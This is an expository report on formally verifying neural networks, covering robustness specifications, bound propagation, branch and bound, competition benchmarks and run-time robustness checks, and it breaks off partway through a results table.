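# Verifying large neural networks without exhaustive enumeration: run-time verification and the mining of input regions

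## What does it mean to verify a neural network over a region of inputs?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement. For a neural network, the requirement usually covers a whole set of inputs, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph, or every position an approaching aircraft might occupy within a certain range. The field exists because engineers want to use networks in cars, aircraft and medical diagnosis, and a trained network may change its answer when the input changes by an amount too small for a person to notice.

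Testing cannot establish that a network meets such a requirement. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a test checks one input. A region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many, so any number of passed tests leaves some unchecked, whereas a proof covers the whole region.

There are limits to what one can prove about a network, though. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) contrasts networks with a program that calculates factorials. One can prove that the program is correct because the factorial has a mathematical definition, but nobody has such a definition for a picture of a cat. Researchers therefore try to verify particular properties that a good network should have, such as stability under small changes or avoiding certain dangerous outputs.

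### Networks and specifications

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, without loops. Layer i takes the vector z₍ᵢ₋₁₎ that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a matrix of weights Wᵢ, adds a vector of biases bᵢ and applies a simple function σ to each component:

zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ z₍ᵢ₋₁₎ + bᵢ)

Training sets the weights and biases, and verification then treats them as constants. Much of the literature focuses on one choice of σ, the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t). A ReLU neuron is on and outputs t when its input t is positive, and otherwise it is off and outputs 0. The final layer often omits the ReLU.

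A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the example from here on:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The network has one input, x, and two hidden neurons. Its output is the first neuron's value minus the second's. The output is 0 when x is negative, equals x when x is between 0 and 1, and is 1 when x is greater than 1.

A specification has two parts, an input region X and a set Y of acceptable outputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the claim to be proved as

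for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

The region X may be a box, a ball, or any other set defined by linear inequalities (a polytope). In the example, let X be the interval [0, 2] and let Y be all numbers up to 1.5. The claim is clearly true, since f never exceeds 1. But nobody can graph a network with hundreds of inputs, so a verifier, the program that searches for a proof, has to establish such claims by calculation.

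Specifications for real systems have the same form. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. In one of the properties they proved, X is the set of situations where the other aircraft is sufficiently far away, and Y is the set of outputs that advise "clear of conflict".

### Local robustness, global robustness and the robustness radius

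The most studied specification is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same class to every input within a distance ε of a reference input x₀. The input region is the ε-ball around x₀, which contains all inputs x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε for a chosen norm ‖·‖. Under the common ℓ∞ norm, each coordinate can change by at most ε, so the ball is a box. If the network assigns x₀ to class c, the output set Y contains the outputs in which c scores higher than every other class.

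How large can ε be before this fails? The answer is the robustness radius of the network at x:

R(f, x) = sup { r ≥ 0 : every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r has the same class as x }

*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a maximum where this formula has a supremum. The difference is small, but the maximum does not always exist. Suppose the example becomes a classifier that outputs "high" when f(x) ≥ 0.5 and "low" otherwise, so that the class changes at x = 0.5. At x = 2 the radius is 1.5, and the whole ball [0.5, 3.5] is "high". At x = 0 the radius is 0.5, but the ball of that radius contains the "high" input 0.5, so there is no largest r. At x = 0.5 the radius is 0.

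That last value shows why local robustness at every point is an unworkable requirement. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, observe that any classifier that uses more than one class has inputs arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. Global robustness, which covers the whole input domain, therefore needs a different definition, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed one in the literature.

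One version, from *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), compares scores instead of classes. Whenever two inputs in the domain lie within δ of each other, the network's scores for each class must differ by less than ε. The example does well by this standard because its slope never exceeds 1, so inputs within 0.1 of each other always receive outputs within 0.1 of each other. Leino and colleagues keep the classes but let the classifier abstain near the boundary. They require only that any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same class if the classifier abstains on neither. If the "high"/"low" classifier abstains on [0.4, 0.6], any "low" input is more than 0.2 away from any "high" one. A classifier that always abstains also passes, so its accuracy must also be reported. In their input-validation paper, Liu and colleagues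 require a robustness radius above some threshold at every input that the network classifies correctly. This is perhaps closest to what a user wants, but it requires an oracle that gives the correct class of every possible input, and no such oracle exists.

Global robustness is also harder to prove than local robustness because it is a relation between two runs of the network, and the inputs to both can vary. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) bases its method on this relation. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz and colleagues encoded two copies of the network, which doubled the number of neurons. Their solver could then handle a few dozen neurons, compared with several hundred for local robustness.

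### Proved, violated, unknown

The simplest way to run a network on a whole region is interval arithmetic. Each neuron receives a lower and an upper limit instead of one number, and the verifier calculates limits for the neuron's output. Interval arithmetic is the crudest form of bound propagation, which means calculating guaranteed limits layer by layer.

On the region [0, 2], the first neuron of the example receives and passes on values in [0, 2]. The second receives x − 1, which lies in [−1, 1], and passes on values in [0, 1]. The output is the first neuron's value minus the second's, so it can be no lower than 0 − 1 and no higher than 2 − 0, and therefore lies within [−1, 2].

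This interval contains every value that f takes, along with many that it never takes. For f to equal 2, the first neuron would have to output 2, which requires x = 2, while the second outputs 0, which requires x ≤ 1. Interval arithmetic includes 2 because it treats the neurons as independent, although both depend on the same x. The upper limit of 2 exceeds 1.5, so the calculation does not prove the claim. It does not refute the claim either, because it has not found an input with an output above 1.5, so the verifier must return "unknown".

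A "violated" result requires a counterexample, a concrete input in X whose output falls outside Y. For example, the input x = 1 would refute the claim that f stays below 0.9 on [0, 2], and anyone could confirm this by running the network once. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, however, a solver may return "violated" because its overestimated output set extends beyond Y, so the answer can be wrong. This report follows the stricter convention of *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), which gives a negative answer only when a counterexample has been found and counts every undecided case as inconclusive.

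A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. An incomplete verifier can still be sound, though people new to the subject often take "incomplete" to mean "unreliable". Interval arithmetic is incomplete, as the example has just shown, so it leaves some properties undecided. But it is sound, because its limits always enclose the true values, so whenever it reports "proved", the property holds.

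The same holds for numbers derived from such a verifier. The input-validation paper by Liu and colleagues uses binary search to estimate a robustness radius. Each step tests the ball whose radius is halfway between the largest radius proved so far and the current upper limit. If the proof succeeds, that radius becomes the new lower end, and otherwise it becomes the new upper limit. The search stops when the gap is small. It closes in on the true radius if the verifier is complete and the starting upper limit was large enough, whereas a sound but incomplete verifier gives a radius that is guaranteed but possibly too small. For the "high"/"low" classifier at x = 2, interval arithmetic can prove a radius of at most 0.25, while the true radius is 1.5.

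Better bounds can greatly narrow such gaps. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe CROWN, a method that bounds each neuron by a linear function and so keeps track of how the output depends on the original input. For an undecided neuron, it bounds ReLU(t) from below by a line λt with a slope λ between 0 and 1. In the example, the first neuron outputs x on [0, 2], so f(x) ≤ x − λ(x − 1). With λ = 0, the right-hand side is x, which again reaches 2. With λ = 1, it is the constant 1, which proves the claim. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. α-CROWN is still incomplete, so it will also return "unknown" on some other problems.

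*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the field's annual competition. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce the counterexample. Time limits also make the distinction between complete and incomplete tools less clear in practice, since a complete verifier that runs out of time has decided nothing.

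Most of these proofs are sound for an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, but a real computer rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues had to set rules for counterexamples so close to the limit that rounding decides whether they count, and they concede that the verdict in such cases depends on the software that runs the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) is about verifying deployed networks rather than this idealised model. Some developers allow for rounding. In the competition report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the makers of PyRAT, a French verification tool, state that the tool's bounds remain sound in floating-point arithmetic and that it is complete for ReLU networks given enough time.

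### Splitting and activation patterns

Complete verifiers commonly achieve completeness through branch and bound. If the verifier returns "unknown" for a region, it splits the region in two and treats each part separately, repeating this until every part is decided.

We can split the example's region at x = 1. On the left part, [0, 1], the first neuron receives values from 0 to 1 and passes x on, while the second receives values from −1 to 0 and outputs 0. So f(x) = x, which is at most 1. On the right part, [1, 2], both neurons pass on what they receive, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The two parts cover the whole region and f(x) is within the limit of 1.5 on both, which proves the property.

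The simplification on the right is essential. Plain intervals on [1, 2] give [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2], which leaves the result "unknown" because the two x's never cancel. They do cancel once both neurons are known to be on, because the network is then a linear function. The alternative is to keep cutting the interval. On a piece of width w to the right of 1, plain intervals give an upper limit of 1 + w, so the halves [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2] both have an upper limit of exactly 1.5 and pass. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) gives a small network where one cut is enough for plain intervals. On [−5, 3] the computed outputs reach 13, above the allowed 12, but on the pieces [−5, −1] and [−1, 3] they stay below 10 and 5 respectively.

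A record of which neurons are on and which are off is an activation pattern. Two neurons allow four patterns on paper. In the example both are off for x < 0, only the first is on between 0 and 1, and both are on above 1. The fourth pattern, with the second neuron on and the first off, would need an x that is greater than 1 and less than 0 at once, so it never occurs. This agrees with a formula that Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, quote for networks with one hidden layer: m neurons in general position and n inputs produce C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n) regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. For m = 2 and n = 1 that is 1 + 2 = 3. Within the region [0, 2] only two of the three patterns matter. (At x = 0 and x = 1 a neuron receives exactly 0, but the formulas on either side agree there, so it makes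 no difference which one the verifier uses.)

Hanin and Rolnick also prove that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex set, however deep the network, and on that set the network computes a single linear function. Checking a linear specification on one such set is comparatively easy, but n undecided neurons can require checking up to 2ⁿ of them.

A pattern does not have to include every neuron. "Second neuron off" is a partial pattern that describes all inputs x ≤ 1. For all of them, f(x) = ReLU(x) ≤ 1, so one short argument covers an unbounded range of inputs. A pattern can therefore serve as the input region of a specification.

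### When to do the proving

In the example, the network could be verified before deployment over every input the system could meet. Wei and Liu argue that this is not feasible for many real systems. An object detector for live video, for instance, would need a proof covering all potential images. If the specification changes with circumstances, the offline proof also has to satisfy the strictest combination of all the specifications.

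A less ambitious plan is to prove the property before deployment on selected regions only. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz and colleagues suggested picking regions in which neurons stay fixed on or off, because proofs are easier there. Region mining here means the heuristic search for promising regions. During use, the system then only has to look up whether the current input falls in a region with a proof. How much this achieves depends on coverage, which can be measured as a share of the input domain or as a share of the inputs met in use. If the domain is [0, 2] and nine in ten inputs met in use lie below 1, a proof for [0, 1] covers half of the domain but 90 per cent of those inputs.

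The remaining possibility is run-time verification, in which the system checks the property during use, on a small region around the current input. Suppose a sensor reads 1.7 with an error of at most 0.1. The region is then [1.6, 1.8]. Plain interval arithmetic, which failed on [0, 2], now gives [1.6, 1.8] − [0.6, 0.8] = [0.8, 1.2], which is within the limit of 1.5, so no splitting is needed. A crude method can be enough when the region is small. However, the check has to finish before the system needs the output, and the system must have a fallback for inputs that fail the check. Leino and colleagues have their classifier abstain. Wei and Liu propose stopping the process and repairing the network, but leave the repair itself to future work.

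## Why does exhaustive verification fail on large networks?

For some small networks, engineers can prove a specification for every input the network might receive, so they need neither run-time checks nor a search for promising regions. Large networks have too many cases to check and too many input dimensions to cover, the bounds are too loose to settle much at once, and the calculation may not fit in memory. More hardware can ease the memory problem, but it helps little with the number of cases, which doubles with every undecided neuron.

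### Too many cases

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network violates a linear specification somewhere in a region. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Listing all the safe regions of a network is #P-hard, which is at least as hard.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete logic puzzle. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The proof builds a network that evaluates the formula, so a verifier for networks can also solve the puzzle.

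A simplified construction works as follows. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and give the network one input per variable, ranging over [0, 1]. For the clause above, add a hidden neuron that computes

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

This neuron outputs 1 when all three parts of the clause are false, and 0 in the other seven cases. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons' outputs over all clauses. With true/false inputs, y₁ equals 1 only if every clause is true.

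Because the inputs are real numbers, setting every variable to 0.5 switches off all the clause neurons, even when the formula has no solution. A second output, y₂, is used to rule out values between 0 and 1. For each variable x, two more neurons compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, and y₂ is the sum of these terms. The formula now has a solution exactly when some input in the box gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that always answered this question quickly could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

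This result concerns the worst case, and particular instances can be much easier. The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark called SAT ReLU, which Ladner and colleagues describe as random 3-SAT formulas turned into networks in much this way. Half of the 100 formulas have a solution. The largest have 100 variables and about 10³⁰ possible assignments, yet four tools decided all 100 instances with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

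Those tools do not try every assignment. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which the previous section applied to a single input interval. On larger networks the verifier usually splits on neurons instead. Suppose it has to prove that the correct class always scores higher than some other class, so that the margin between the two scores stays positive:

1. The verifier propagates bounds through the network. A neuron is undecided if its input can be either negative or positive within the region. Every other neuron is always on or always off there.
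2. It computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, it has proved the property on this region.
3. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, typically by following the gradient towards smaller margins. If it finds one, the property is false and the search ends.
4. If it finds none, it picks an undecided neuron and creates two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The neuron is linear in each, so the bounds become tighter, and other neurons may become decided as a result.
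5. It repeats the process from step 2 on each subproblem until none is left or the time runs out.

With k undecided neurons at the start, there can be up to 2ᵏ final cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and 10³⁰ for 100. The actual number is usually far smaller, since a successful proof near the top of the tree removes every case below it. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, also needs little computation per case. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, it builds the on/off conditions into the bound calculation, so it avoids solving a linear program for each case and can bound thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). But in the worst case, a search that runs a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more undecided neurons in the same time.

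In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) ran an exact mixed-integer solver on 100 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The solver represents each undecided neuron by a yes/no variable. Its running time grew almost exponentially with the number of these variables, from milliseconds to hundreds of seconds, and many runs reached the 2,500-second limit.

The paper's own method, E-Globe, reduces this computation by accepting a small uncertainty about the worst margin in the region. It finds an upper limit on that margin by rewriting each undecided ReLU exactly. The neuron's input t becomes p − q, where p and q are both at least 0 and their product is 0, so p equals ReLU(t). A standard optimiser can then search for an input with a small margin. Any solution it finds corresponds to a real input to the original network (up to a tiny numerical tolerance), so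 the worst margin can be no higher than that input's margin. Branch and bound supplies the lower limit. The search ends with a proof if the lower limit is positive, or with a counterexample if the upper limit is negative. Otherwise, it ends when the two limits are within a chosen tolerance of each other.

The last outcome may leave the property undecided, so Li and colleagues class the method as incomplete. They report that it is two to three orders of magnitude faster than the mixed-integer solver, depending on the tolerance. However, they demonstrate this on a single difficult image, and α,β-CROWN would have been a more demanding comparison. "Global" in the method's name refers to the worst point within one ε-ball, so the method does not verify a network globally.

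### Too many dimensions

Even if each proof were instant, covering the input domain with small regions would be hopeless for images. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If each pixel takes a value between 0 and 1, the input domain is the cube [0, 1]⁷⁸⁴. A box of half-width 0.1 is 0.2 wide, so it takes five boxes to cover each axis and

5⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁵⁴⁸

boxes to cover the cube. A computer that had checked a billion boxes per second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10²⁷ of them. By comparison, the same grid needs only 5⁵ = 3,125 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network.

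By the same calculation, local robustness proofs cover very little of the input domain. MNIST has 10,000 test images. If a verifier proved robustness at radius 0.1 around every one, the proofs would together cover at most about 10⁻⁵⁴⁴ of the domain.

Fewer than 10⁵⁴⁸ proofs may be enough, because a single proof can cover a much larger region when the network behaves simply there, as the partial pattern "second neuron off" did in the previous section. Most of the cube consists of images that look like random noise, and nobody needs a guarantee for those. But nobody can write down the set of realistic images as an input region, so exhaustive verification still has to cover the whole cube.

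Dimension also determines how a verifier should split a problem. Halving every input range once produces 32 boxes for five inputs, but about 10²³⁶ for 784. PyRAT therefore splits the inputs on small networks and the neurons on larger ReLU networks. Its running time on an image then depends more on the number of undecided neurons than on the number of pixels, and the number of undecided neurons depends on how tight the bounds are.

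### Bounds that are too loose

Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example of how interval arithmetic loses information. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. A first layer computes their sum and their difference:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂

A second layer adds the results, z = y₁ + y₂. The x₂ terms cancel, so z = 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives the correct range, [−2, 2], for both y₁ and y₂, but then adds the two ranges to get [−4, 4] for z. This is twice as wide as the true range because interval arithmetic again treats y₁ and y₂ as independent.

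CROWN avoids this error by working backwards from the output. It starts with z = y₁ + y₂, substitutes the formulas for y₁ and y₂, and simplifies this to z = 2x₁ before inserting any numbers. The other terms cancel in the formula, so the result is exact.

In a deeper network, the excess width from each layer becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose a network repeats the layer that computes the sum and the difference. Two applications turn (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, 2x₂), so the true range doubles every two layers, while the interval range doubles at every layer. After ten layers the true values lie in [−32, 32], but interval arithmetic gives [−1024, 1024]. More generally, Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the interval widths grow like ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ (2 in this example) is the spectral radius, or largest absolute eigenvalue, of the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute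 value.

ReLUs cause a loss in CROWN as well. If a neuron's input t ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, CROWN bounds the output from above by the straight line

u(t − l)/(u − l)

For a range [−r, r], this line has the value r/2 at t = 0, where the true output is 0. The possible error is therefore proportional to the width of the range. Loose bounds in one layer produce worse lines in the next, which loosen the bounds further. Loose bounds also leave more neurons undecided, because a wider range is more likely to include zero. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases in branch and bound.

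Larger input regions have the same effect. On ten MNIST images, Li and colleagues compared the lower bounds from α-CROWN with the true worst margins. At radius 0.01 the average error was 0.47, or about 7 per cent of the true value. At radius 0.1 it was 35.5, which is about 76 times as large and about five times the true value. α-CROWN took roughly a tenth of a second per image, while the exact solver averaged 161 seconds at the larger radius.

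### Too little memory

Bound propagation with CROWN needs more memory than running the network because the verifier stores both the weights and the coefficients that link the output to each layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory use on a network with 4,096 inputs, a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and one output. The first weight matrix alone takes up about 4 GB. With a batch of 2,048 inputs and a radius of 0.01, peak memory was about 26.8 GB. The GPUs available in the 2026 competition had at most 24 GB, so this calculation would have needed a smaller batch to fit on any of them.

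They then divided both the weights and the coefficients between two GPUs, a technique called tensor parallelism, which cut the memory each GPU needed almost exactly in half, to about 13.5 GB. Computing tight limits for neurons inside the divided layers would require the GPUs to exchange data constantly, so the method uses interval arithmetic there instead, which gives looser limits.

For the wide network, Vorobyov and Ilyushin report only memory use. They tested how dividing the calculation affects the tightness of the bounds on MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two layers, the divided calculation agreed with the original to within 10⁻⁷. With four layers, the bounds differed by up to 5.6, and with six by up to 792. The bounds were still sound, but bounds that are off by several hundred in a class score are unlikely to prove anything.

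An alternative, fully sharded data parallelism, keeps the bounds bit-for-bit identical. Each GPU permanently stores only its share of the weights, and the GPUs assemble the full matrix for one layer at a time. This reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on networks with layers at least 4,096 neurons wide. It saves less memory than tensor parallelism because every GPU still holds all the coefficients.

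Neither figure applies once branch and bound starts. The verifier stores separate adjustable slopes for the neurons in each subproblem. On a six-layer MNIST network with only 1.5 MB of weights, these slopes occupied about 1.5 GB when the verifier processed up to 4,096 subproblems at a time, so dividing the weights saved nothing. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore suggest dividing the slopes next. Of all the obstacles, memory looks the most like an ordinary engineering problem, since smaller batches use less of it but take longer.

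### What the best tools can solve

The 2026 competition illustrates how these obstacles combine. Thirteen tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost, and the time limits within each benchmark were generally capped at six hours in total. α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck, a tool written largely with an AI coding assistant, decided 3,108.

These are α,β-CROWN's results on four of the benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

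| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Input dimensions | Time limit per instance | Instances | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 min on average | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

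When Katz and colleagues introduced the ACAS Xu properties, verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 instances in under two minutes each.

More instances went undecided on the image benchmarks, where other tools did worse than the winner, α,β-CROWN. PyRAT, which came third overall, left 81 CIFAR-100 instances and 90 TinyImageNet instances undecided. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that looks for counterexamples and then tries α-CROWN without splitting, found 33 violations on CIFAR-100, as many as α,β-CROWN. But it proved none of the other instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so the lack of splitting may not explain the whole difference.

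The organisers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, which made the remaining set harder than a random sample. The undecided share is therefore not a failure rate for typical images. A less selective figure comes from Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who trained six image classifiers for provable robustness and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, about 5 per cent, though the share was 14 per cent for one network.

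The training reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, Kaulen's two networks classified only about 57 per cent of the test images correctly, and the verifier could certify about 35 per cent as both correct and robust.

### Why the number of parameters is misleading

VGG-16 is by far the largest image network in the table, but it looks like the easiest to verify because of its input regions. The specifications range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. If only one pixel can change, most neurons receive almost the same input throughout the region and are clearly on or off, so the verifier has few neurons left to split. Eighteen such proofs are evidence that a verifier can process a network of this size, but they do not verify the whole network, since each covers only a small region around one image.

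The LSNC-ReLU benchmark, which tests whether a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable, uses a much smaller network with 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80 instances, 68 of them with a proof. PyRAT, which had proved 15 of the 18 VGG-16 properties, proved none here and found eight violations. A tool can therefore succeed on a network with 138 million parameters and fail on one with 275 if the smaller network has to satisfy a harder property over a larger part of its domain.

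Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University built Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network without changing its outputs but turns some of its decided neurons into undecided ones. The two leading tools decided all 120 original and rewritten instances in Li and Nguyen's benchmark, while PyRAT decided 94. The rewriting also changes the network's size, so the experiment is not perfectly controlled, but it shows that the difficulty of verification depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself.

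Size still matters because a larger network generally has more neurons that can be undecided. When Kaulen widened his CIFAR-10 network for radius 2/255, timeouts rose from 658 to 1,433. But at radius 8/255, widening it made almost no difference (134 timeouts against 132).

### Properties that compare two inputs

All of these specifications concern one run of the network at a time. Global robustness is harder to verify because it relates two runs. In the earlier example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) on [0, 2], we might want to prove that inputs within 0.1 of each other have outputs within 0.1 of each other. Interval arithmetic bounds each output separately, without using the fact that the inputs are close together. It places each output in [−1, 2], which shows only that the two outputs differ by at most 3.

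The usual remedy is the two-copy encoding from the previous section, with a constraint that keeps the two inputs close. If each copy has k undecided neurons, there are up to 2²ᵏ cases, the square of the number for one copy. The inputs also range over the whole domain instead of a small ball, so far fewer neurons are decided from the start.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, built a method on this encoding. To avoid the problem that every classifier changes its answer somewhere, they require stability only where the network is confident:

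for all x and x′ that are close together, if conf(f(x)) > κ, then f(x) and f(x′) have the same class.

Here conf is the highest probability the network assigns to any class, and κ is a threshold the user chooses. Two nearby inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary are acceptable as long as the network is unsure about both. The same formula can express fairness when x and x′ differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and are close in everything else.

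Confidence comes from the softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities using exponentials. The verifier they used, Marabou, handles only functions made of linear pieces. Athavale and colleagues therefore replaced softmax with an approximation that compares each score with the highest of the others and passes the difference through an S-shaped curve of 35 straight segments. They proved a limit on the error for n classes:

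(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

where δ is the error of the segmented curve, 0.005 in their implementation. With two classes the limit is just 0.01. With ten it is 0.51, more than half the confidence scale, so the method is much better suited to yes/no decisions than to recognising digits.

They tested it on networks of up to 50 neurons, trained on four tables of personal data such as credit applications and census records. They took 50 seconds or less to prove robustness for three of the networks at every confidence above 0.5. The fourth, trained on German credit data, had counterexamples below a confidence of 0.7 but none above 0.75.

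One fairness test used a network that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The verifier took 26 seconds to find two people who differed in ethnicity and received different predictions, with a confidence above 0.99 for one of them. Proving that no such pair exists with a confidence above 0.999 took 171 minutes. This guarantee is narrow because it covers only predictions about which the network is almost certain.

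These networks had up to 50 neurons, so they were hardly larger than those that Katz and colleagues had handled seven years earlier. There have been signs of progress since 2024. The 2026 competition introduced a specification language that can refer to several networks, or to several runs of one network. Two new benchmarks used it on ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each. Judging by their names, one checks whether two networks are equivalent and the other whether the output moves in a consistent direction as an input increases. α,β-CROWN decided all 100 instances, proving 46 and finding violations in 54. But Ladner and colleagues have not yet received descriptions of these benchmarks, and without knowing how large the input regions are, we can't tell how close this result comes to global verification.

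### Where exhaustive verification works

Covering the whole domain can be realistic for a controller with only a few inputs. The Cersyve benchmark in the 2026 competition consists of control tasks whose states have two to six dimensions. Each network has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and combines a controller, a model of the system's dynamics and a safety certificate, which is a learned function that marks states as safe. The verifier must show that every marked state satisfies the safety constraints and that the system never leaves the marked set.

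The input region is the entire bounded state space. Three tools decided all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six, with an average time limit of about a minute and a half. If the real system behaves like the model inside the network, a run-time check of the same property could add nothing to the six proofs.

Even a very large network can be feasible to verify if it has few inputs. Another benchmark, TLLVerifyBench, uses networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and its specifications cover the whole square [−2, 2]². α,β-CROWN proved 20 of the 32 properties and refuted the other 12. These networks have a lattice structure that makes fast verification possible, so the result may not carry over to an ordinary network of the same size.

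Researchers have also tried to bring image-based controllers into this range by reducing the number of inputs. The LinearizeNN benchmark contains a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A second network, attached to the first, generates each image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two values for changes in the surroundings. This reduces the input from thousands of dimensions to four, and several tools decided all 60 instances. The proofs apply to every image the generator can produce within the tested ranges, but a real camera may produce images that the generator cannot.

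## How can a network be verified on each input as it arrives?

Global robustness concerns every input x in the domain and, for each x, every x′ close to it. Nobody can describe all those inputs in advance when they are images from a camera. A run-time check doesn't need such a description, because it takes the one input x that has arrived and checks whether the network is robust for every x′ close to it.

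This makes the number of proofs manageable. Covering the MNIST cube took about 10⁵⁴⁸ boxes, whereas a camera that takes 30 pictures a second requires 108,000 proofs an hour, one for each picture. But if the system has to act on every picture, each proof must finish in about 33 milliseconds, unless the system can reuse proofs from similar earlier pictures.

Verifying each input as it arrives gives a weaker guarantee than verifying all inputs before deployment. Engineers cannot promise in advance that the check will succeed on the inputs that matter. At run time nobody knows the correct class, so the check can show only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

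### Measuring the robustness radius

Earlier run-time checks compared a system's output with known safety limits, but an image classifier has no such limits. In their input-validation paper, Liu and colleagues suggested that stability could help identify wrong answers. They measured the robustness radius of each input and found that it was usually much larger when the network's answer was correct.

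The measurement uses the binary search described earlier to find the radius, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel. On their first network, the search started between 0 and 0.256. Suppose the true radius is 0.0227. A complete verifier fails to prove robustness at 0.128, 0.064 and 0.032, succeeds at 0.016, fails at 0.024, succeeds at 0.020 and 0.022, fails at 0.023, and succeeds at 0.0225. The two ends of the search range are now less than 0.001 apart, so the search stops after nine calls and returns 0.0225.

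That first network was tiny, with three hidden layers of 30 neurons and ten outputs. It classified 95.82 per cent of MNIST test images correctly. In complete mode, a call to the verifier, ERAN, took 11 seconds on average on a desktop processor, so nine calls would take over a minute and a half. In incomplete mode, a call took about a quarter of a second.

The approximate radii from the incomplete mode were between 44 and 100 per cent of the exact ones, apart from a few that came out as zero. An underestimate can cause the system to reject a correct answer. To be useful for run-time verification, the approximate radii must still separate correct answers from wrong ones.

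Liu and colleagues tested this on two larger convolutional networks, for which they used only the incomplete mode. On the MNIST one, the exact radii were still out of reach after several days of computation. They compared correctly classified images, misclassified images and adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered to cause a wrong answer. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes such an image by moving every pixel a fixed distance in the direction that increases the network's error. The Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump attacks search for the smallest change that works. These are the average radii for ten images of each kind:

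| Images | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 0.0175 | 0.0017 |
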